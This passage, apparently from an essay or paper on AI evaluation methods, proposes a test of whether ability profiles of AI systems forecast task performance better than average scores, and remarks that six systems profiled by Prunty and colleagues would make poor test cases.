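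A fair test would start by profiling a group of systems on one set of items. The evaluators would then collect new tasks, including unusual combinations such as hard planning with very simple language, and rate their demands before testing any system on them. For each task they would make one forecast from a system's average score, one from the average and a single difficulty rating, and one from its profile. The same design would work for tests that isolate one ability. A system with a high percentile in metacognition should notice more of its own mistakes at work than one with the same average score but a low percentile.

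The profile should improve forecasts most when two systems have similar averages but different strengths. If it does not help even then, separate estimates are of little use for forecasting. The six systems that Prunty and colleagues profiled would be poor test cases, because their profiles have very similar shapes and almost any weighting of the abilities puts the same two at the top.
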